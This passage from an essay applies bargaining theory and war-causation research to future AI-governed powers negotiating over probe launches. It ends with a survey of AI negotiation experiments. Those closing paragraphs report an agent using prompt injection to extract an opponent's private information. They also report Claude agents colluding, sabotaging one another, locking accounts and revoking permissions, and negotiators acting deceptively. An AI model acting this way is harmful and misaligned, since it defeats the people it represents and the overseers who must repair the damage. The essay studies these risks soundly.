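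The obstacle is that getting both powers to be honest requires an outside subsidy. Each would tell the truth if its claims couldn't affect its own price. The rival could pay g, as reported by the first power, while the first power received h, as reported by the rival. But h is greater than g in every deal, so somebody else would have to cover the difference. The subsidy would average 1/6, the entire benefit of the deals, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other procedure could work with a smaller one.

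Without a subsidy, the two powers can do no better than each naming a price and splitting the difference if the offer exceeds the demand. In equilibrium, the first power demands 2g/3 + 1/4 and the rival offers 2h/3 + 1/12. If g is 0.45 and h is 0.6, the demand is 0.55 and the offer is 0.48, so they reach no deal, even though a price of 0.5 would have benefited both. They agree only when h exceeds g by at least 1/4. They therefore miss 44% of the worthwhile deals, but those are the least valuable ones, so the average benefit is still 9/64, or 84% of what was possible.

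| Procedure | When the powers make a deal | Share of the possible benefit |
|--|--|--|
| Both values are known | h is greater than g | 100% |
| Best procedure with hidden values | h exceeds g by at least 1/4 | 84% |
| Price fixed in advance at 1/2 | h is above 1/2 and g is below it | 75% |
| Broker who maximises its own profit | h exceeds g by at least 1/2 | 50%, half of which goes to the broker |

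A 16% loss is not catastrophic, and a fixed price does nearly as well while giving nobody a reason to lie. The theorem also has exceptions. If g could only be 1 or 4 and h could only be 0 or 3, a price of 2 would produce every worthwhile deal. The powers could also agree to a procedure before they learned their own values. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention procedures from earlier work that are fully efficient without a subsidy, but some participants who already know their values would expect to lose from them.

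Having more parties can help or hurt. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, a paper on ways around the theorem, cites several proofs that the losses vanish as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. But five powers make a small market, and restraint benefits every opponent of a launch, whichever of them pays for it. Each opponent therefore has a reason to understate how much the launch would harm it and let the others pay.

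Whether a bargain fails can also depend on how rights are divided at the start. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) finds that the obstacle to a bargain can be smaller when each party starts with some of the identical assets being traded than when one party owns them all. Dividing tradable launch permits among the powers might therefore make a bargain easier to reach than giving them all to one power.

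### Pretending to want a launch

In the earlier example of side payments, a launch would bring the keen power 2 and leave each of the other four worse off by 1, so each of the four pays 0.6 for restraint. A power with no wish to launch could falsely claim that a launch would bring it 2, and collect the same 2.4.

The other four should pay only if they think the claim is probably true. They would lose 4 in total from a launch, so paying 2.4 is worthwhile if there is more than a 60% chance that the power would otherwise launch. They could reduce the offer to 2, the least that a power that really wants to launch would accept, but the chance would still have to be above 50%. If most such claims are bluffs, the four should refuse to pay, and a power that was telling the truth will then launch. If all five powers bluffed and got paid, each would pay and receive 2.4, and nobody would gain. But a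 power that refused to bluff while the others did would pay 2.4 and receive nothing.

Giving every power a veto shifts the incentive to lie to the powers whose consent the keen power must buy. In the version where the keen power would gain 7, it pays each of the other four 1.6 for consent. If one of them claims that it would lose 2 instead of 1, it receives 2.4 under an equal split of the apparent surplus. If all four make that claim, their stated losses total 8, which is more than 7, and the launch doesn't happen, even though with payments it would have benefited everyone.

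Evidence about a power's past behaviour and inspection of its plans would help to expose bluffs. A power could still build probes it doesn't want, as Ord feared, but the expense would discourage some bluffers. The other powers might do best to agree in advance on a modest fixed payment and accept that it will occasionally go to a bluffer.

### Why rational powers might fight

When talks fail, the powers may go to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight, given that war destroys things they could have divided. In his example, two states bargaining over $100 could instead fight a war that would cost each of them $20 and give each an even chance of winning everything. War is then worth $30 to each on average, so both should prefer any split that gives each more than that.

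Fearon considers three reasons why rational states might still fight. They may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, they may be unable to commit to an agreement, or the thing in dispute may be impossible to divide.

Private information can make a risky demand worthwhile. Suppose Y's cost of war could be anything from $0 to $40, and only Y knows the figure. X, whose own cost is $20, makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. Y would always accept an even split, which gives X $50. If X demands $60 instead, Y will reject the demand if its cost is below $10, so X accepts a 25% risk of war but raises its expected payoff to $52.50. Fearon shows that cheap talk beforehand doesn't reduce the risk in a game of this kind, at least if X doesn't randomise its demands, because every type of Y would claim to be willing to fight.

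Sometimes a power would weaken its position by proving its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians underestimated the Japanese army. Japan's leaders could not expect the Russians to believe them if they simply said it was stronger, and explaining how they planned to win might have ruined the plan.

AI might ease this problem considerably. Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that two AGIs could copy themselves and let the copies inspect each other. The copies would report only what the originals needed to reach a bargain, so neither side would reveal its military secrets. AI advisers might also learn more from an opponent's behaviour than human leaders have. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own side's chances of winning because an adversary stood firm.

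But Clifton argues that AI systems might become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another or build transparent successors. A power that paused to make its systems transparent could fall behind in the meantime. Clifton also argues that, even much later, a civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many details that a rival could discover it only by running simulations that need a lot of computing power. The rival would still have to check that it had the right details.

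Some AI systems might also have goals that make fighting more attractive. If each state in Fearon's example valued every dollar its rival lost at 50 cents, neither would accept less than about $43, and the range of possible agreements would shrink from $30–70 to $43–57. At a full dollar, the range would disappear. Clifton warns that developers could produce such spite by accident if they selected AI systems for outperforming their opponents. A system might then learn to give up some of its own score to lower a rival's.

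### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two powers can know everything about each other and still be unable to trust a deal if each would gain most by breaking it. Fearon compares them to gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. A power that would gain a decisive advantage by launching first has a similar incentive.

Suppose that striking first raises a state's chance of winning the $100 from 50% to 75%. After the $20 cost, a surprise attack is worth $55. Each state therefore needs more than $55 to keep the peace, so no split of the $100 can satisfy both. If the first striker won just 65% of the time, an attack would be worth $45, and any split that gave each state between $45 and $55 would keep the peace.

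Fearon doubts that this extreme case has caused many wars. Even in July 1914, when European leaders overestimated the advantages of attack, they did not conclude that someone would have to strike regardless of what diplomacy achieved. He thinks such advantages more often make other problems worse by narrowing the range of workable deals. Probes that nobody could catch after launch might come closer to the extreme case than any weapon of 1914.

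The natural remedy is a promise that the power cannot break. AI-governed powers might write a treaty into their own systems or build a shared successor to carry it out, options that human governments don't have. Clifton cites a proof that, with full information, parties who can make conditional commitments and use a shared random device can reach any efficient outcome that gives each more than it could secure alone. But as with forecasts, each power would struggle to rule out that another had a second, hidden system.

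### Shifting power

A power that expects to grow has a reason to delay a bargain, and its rivals have a reason to act before it grows. Suppose X and Y will share 100 units of resources this decade and another 100 in the next. X would have a 20% chance of winning a war now, but an 80% chance by the next decade. Each side would lose 20 units in a war, and the winner would take all the resources not yet shared out. Fighting now is therefore worth 140 units to Y and 20 to X, on average. Both would do better if Y took 75 units in each decade and X took 25. But in the second decade X could demand all 100, since a war would then be worth nothing to Y. Even if X gave up everything in the first decade, Y would get only 100 in total by waiting, so Y attacks now.

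This can happen even if Y doesn't fear an attack because, as Fearon points out, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later. It can happen even when both sides understand each other's motives perfectly and agree about the odds.

AI would probably make this worse, because it could compress large shifts in power into a few years. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to the race for superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds it. Rivals may also struggle to tell how fast an AI programme is improving, and could attack to prevent an advance that was never going to happen.

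The growing power can best respond by giving away some of its future strength. If X could cap its later chance of winning at 40%, Y would get up to 100 units now and 40 later, in total as much as it would expect from war. X would get 60 units instead of 20, so a slightly lower cap would leave both better off than fighting. For this reason, states that gained territory in classical European diplomacy sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains. A leading AI power might share computing capacity or let its rivals hold part of the hardware it needed to expand.

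Concessions can create the same problem when they give the other side more power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns thought he would use them to press for more. The Winter War followed. A power asked to give up a site for solar collectors near the Sun would have similar worries.

### Stakes that are hard to divide

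Fearon is least convinced by the idea that states fight because what they want can't be divided. Most disputes involve several issues, and states can usually offer money, trade concessions on other matters, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. A launch can't be divided, but the powers can still bargain over its date, its direction and the probes' instructions.

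Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are another commitment problem. If two states toss a coin for a holy site worth $100, each expects $50, compared with $30 from war. But after the toss the loser has nothing and still expects $30 from war, so it is hard to make it honour the result.

AI could help enforce the result of the toss. Beforehand, both powers could inspect an AI and then give it control of the disputed site and its defences, with instructions to serve the winner. Once the loser's chance of winning a war fell below 20%, fighting would no longer be worth the $20 cost.

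### Different standards of fairness

Powers that intend to be fair can still demand more between them than there is. In the earlier dispute over 100 units of energy, of which X can use at most 50, Nash's rule gives X 50 units, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives Y 67 units. If X insists on the first rule and Y on the second, their demands add up to 117 units.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), by Julian Stastny and colleagues, showed that AI agents could fail to cooperate because they followed different norms. The study used reinforcement learning to train agents in simple games with several efficient outcomes, and different agents learned to favour different outcomes. Agents could cooperate with partners that followed the same norm, but often did badly with partners whose norms conflicted with theirs. They cooperated much more when they could switch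 norms, but an agent that readily accepts its partner's norm is easy to exploit, and one that is harder to exploit will sometimes fail to reach an agreement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a compromise, which Clifton recommends as a model for further work. A power can sometimes accept an offer it thinks unfair, but it must refuse often enough that the other side doesn't profit from making such offers. In the energy dispute, Y thinks X deserves 33 units, and X demands 50. If Y accepts 65% of the time, X gets 32.5 units on average, slightly less than the share Y considers fair. X then has no reason to exaggerate its standards, and the two still reach a deal about two-thirds of the time.

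AI developers have begun to face this choice. According to 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese report relaying the Financial Times, Anthropic is studying what "negotiation norms" its models should follow when they deal with agents whose goals conflict with theirs. If rival developers settle on different norms, their systems could disagree in the same way. A common standard would help, though a power would be reluctant to adopt one that consistently gave it the smaller share.

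### Threats and the race to commit

A power can also profit by threatening to do something it doesn't want to do. Suppose each of five powers would lose 1 unit if any of them launched probes. One power programs its probes to launch unless each of the others pays it 0.6 units. If the others believe the threat, they pay, because each loses less that way, and the threatening power gains 2.4 units. If they refuse, it loses 1 unit, so the threat is worth making unless the chance of refusal is above about 71%.

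The others can protect themselves by committing never to give in to a threat. If the first power learns of this in time, it has nothing to gain from threatening them. But whoever commits first has the advantage, so every power has a reason to hurry. If one commits to launching unless the others give in, and the others commit to refusing before either side learns what the other has done, the launch goes ahead and everyone loses.

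AI could make such commitments easier to prove, but Clifton points out that powers may still commit without knowing what others have committed to. More credible promises could even lead to more threats. A power might reduce the danger by making its commitments conditional, so that if they clashed with a rival's, both powers would move on to a second bargaining procedure. Developers could also tell AI systems not to make permanent commitments before anyone has thought them through.

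Another proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal. A power would design its AI to react to a threat of some harmless act, such as simulating clouds, just as it would to a threat against something the power cares about. A rival might then threaten the harmless act instead, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. This works only if the rival finds the harmless threat at least as effective, and the power may still have to give in to the rival's demands.

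### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are an example of what Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call a safe Pareto improvement. This is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off however the original game would have gone, and better off in at least one case. The players don't have to agree on who should win to accept such a change.

Suppose two powers leave a dispute to AI delegates, each of which can insist or yield. If both insist, they fight. The powers could instruct their delegates to choose exactly as before, but to take a token penalty instead of fighting if both insist.

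| X's delegate | Y's delegate | Original payoffs (X, Y) | Payoffs with a token penalty (X, Y) |
|--|--|--|--|
| Insists | Insists | −5, −5 | −1, −1 |
| Insists | Yields | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Yields | Insists | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Yields | Yields | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

This depends on the delegates behaving "exactly as before". In one equilibrium of the original game, each delegate insists one time in seven, for an average payoff of 1.86. If they keep to this after the change, the average rises to 1.94. But if they notice that a clash is now less serious, each will insist one time in three in the corresponding equilibrium, and the average falls to 1.67, leaving both powers worse off than they were when a clash was more dangerous.

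The delegates must therefore treat the token penalty as though it were the real fight, and each power must be able to verify that the other's delegate does so. The powers must also believe that the change won't affect how the delegates play. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states a common form of this assumption, that games with the same structure have corresponding outcomes once the players discard any option that is always worse than another. The paper also considers promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do, which would require less access to a rival's AI.

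A power that maximises expected utility needs a reason to adopt the change. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies players who submit programs that can read one another's code. If their first choices clash, the programs renegotiate to an outcome that is better for both. Under fairly mild assumptions about their beliefs, players prefer to allow renegotiation, and each can secure at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. In the table, that payoff is 1, much better than −5. The method doesn't guarantee more than that, so the powers still have to bargain over the rest.

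### Experiments with AI negotiators

AI agents already bargain on behalf of people who want different things. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), they bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted, and the agents then negotiated without further human help. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

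In two parallel markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all the markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and those with Opus rated theirs 4.05. A power with inferior AI might similarly accept poor terms without realising it, and one that suspected this might refuse to let AI negotiate.

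An agent may also misunderstand the side it represents. For Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. The agents' rankings of ten books agreed with their people's own on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about these preferences, not because they traded poorly. According to 凤凰网科技, agents told to be ruthless did slightly better, while some cooperative ones knowingly took books their people wanted less so that everyone would get one. A longer interview would presumably have helped, but a coalition of states might struggle to say what it wanted even in a long interview.

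It is less clear that better models negotiate better in general. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared people with four language models, including in six scenarios where one side had more bargaining power. They found that the models used a narrow range of strategies and were occasionally deceptive, and that more advanced models did not negotiate better. Those models are now old, and Anthropic's experiments instead measured how two models fared in the same market.

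In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues held a competition to write instructions for AI negotiators and ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the resulting agents. Warm agents did better overall, though dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. One agent tried to make its opponent reveal private information through prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into a message to manipulate the AI that reads it. A power that feared this might keep its AI from reading a rival's messages, and the AI then couldn't bargain with that rival.

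In these markets, the worst possible outcome was no deal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of Claude agents failed to coordinate, colluded and sabotaged one another. In one, reported in 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (2026), three agents competed for control of a single system. Over four hours they locked one another's accounts and revoked one another's permissions before negotiating a ceasefire, apologising and calling in humans to clean up. They could make peace after the damage because humans could still repair it, whereas nobody could repair the damage from a launch.
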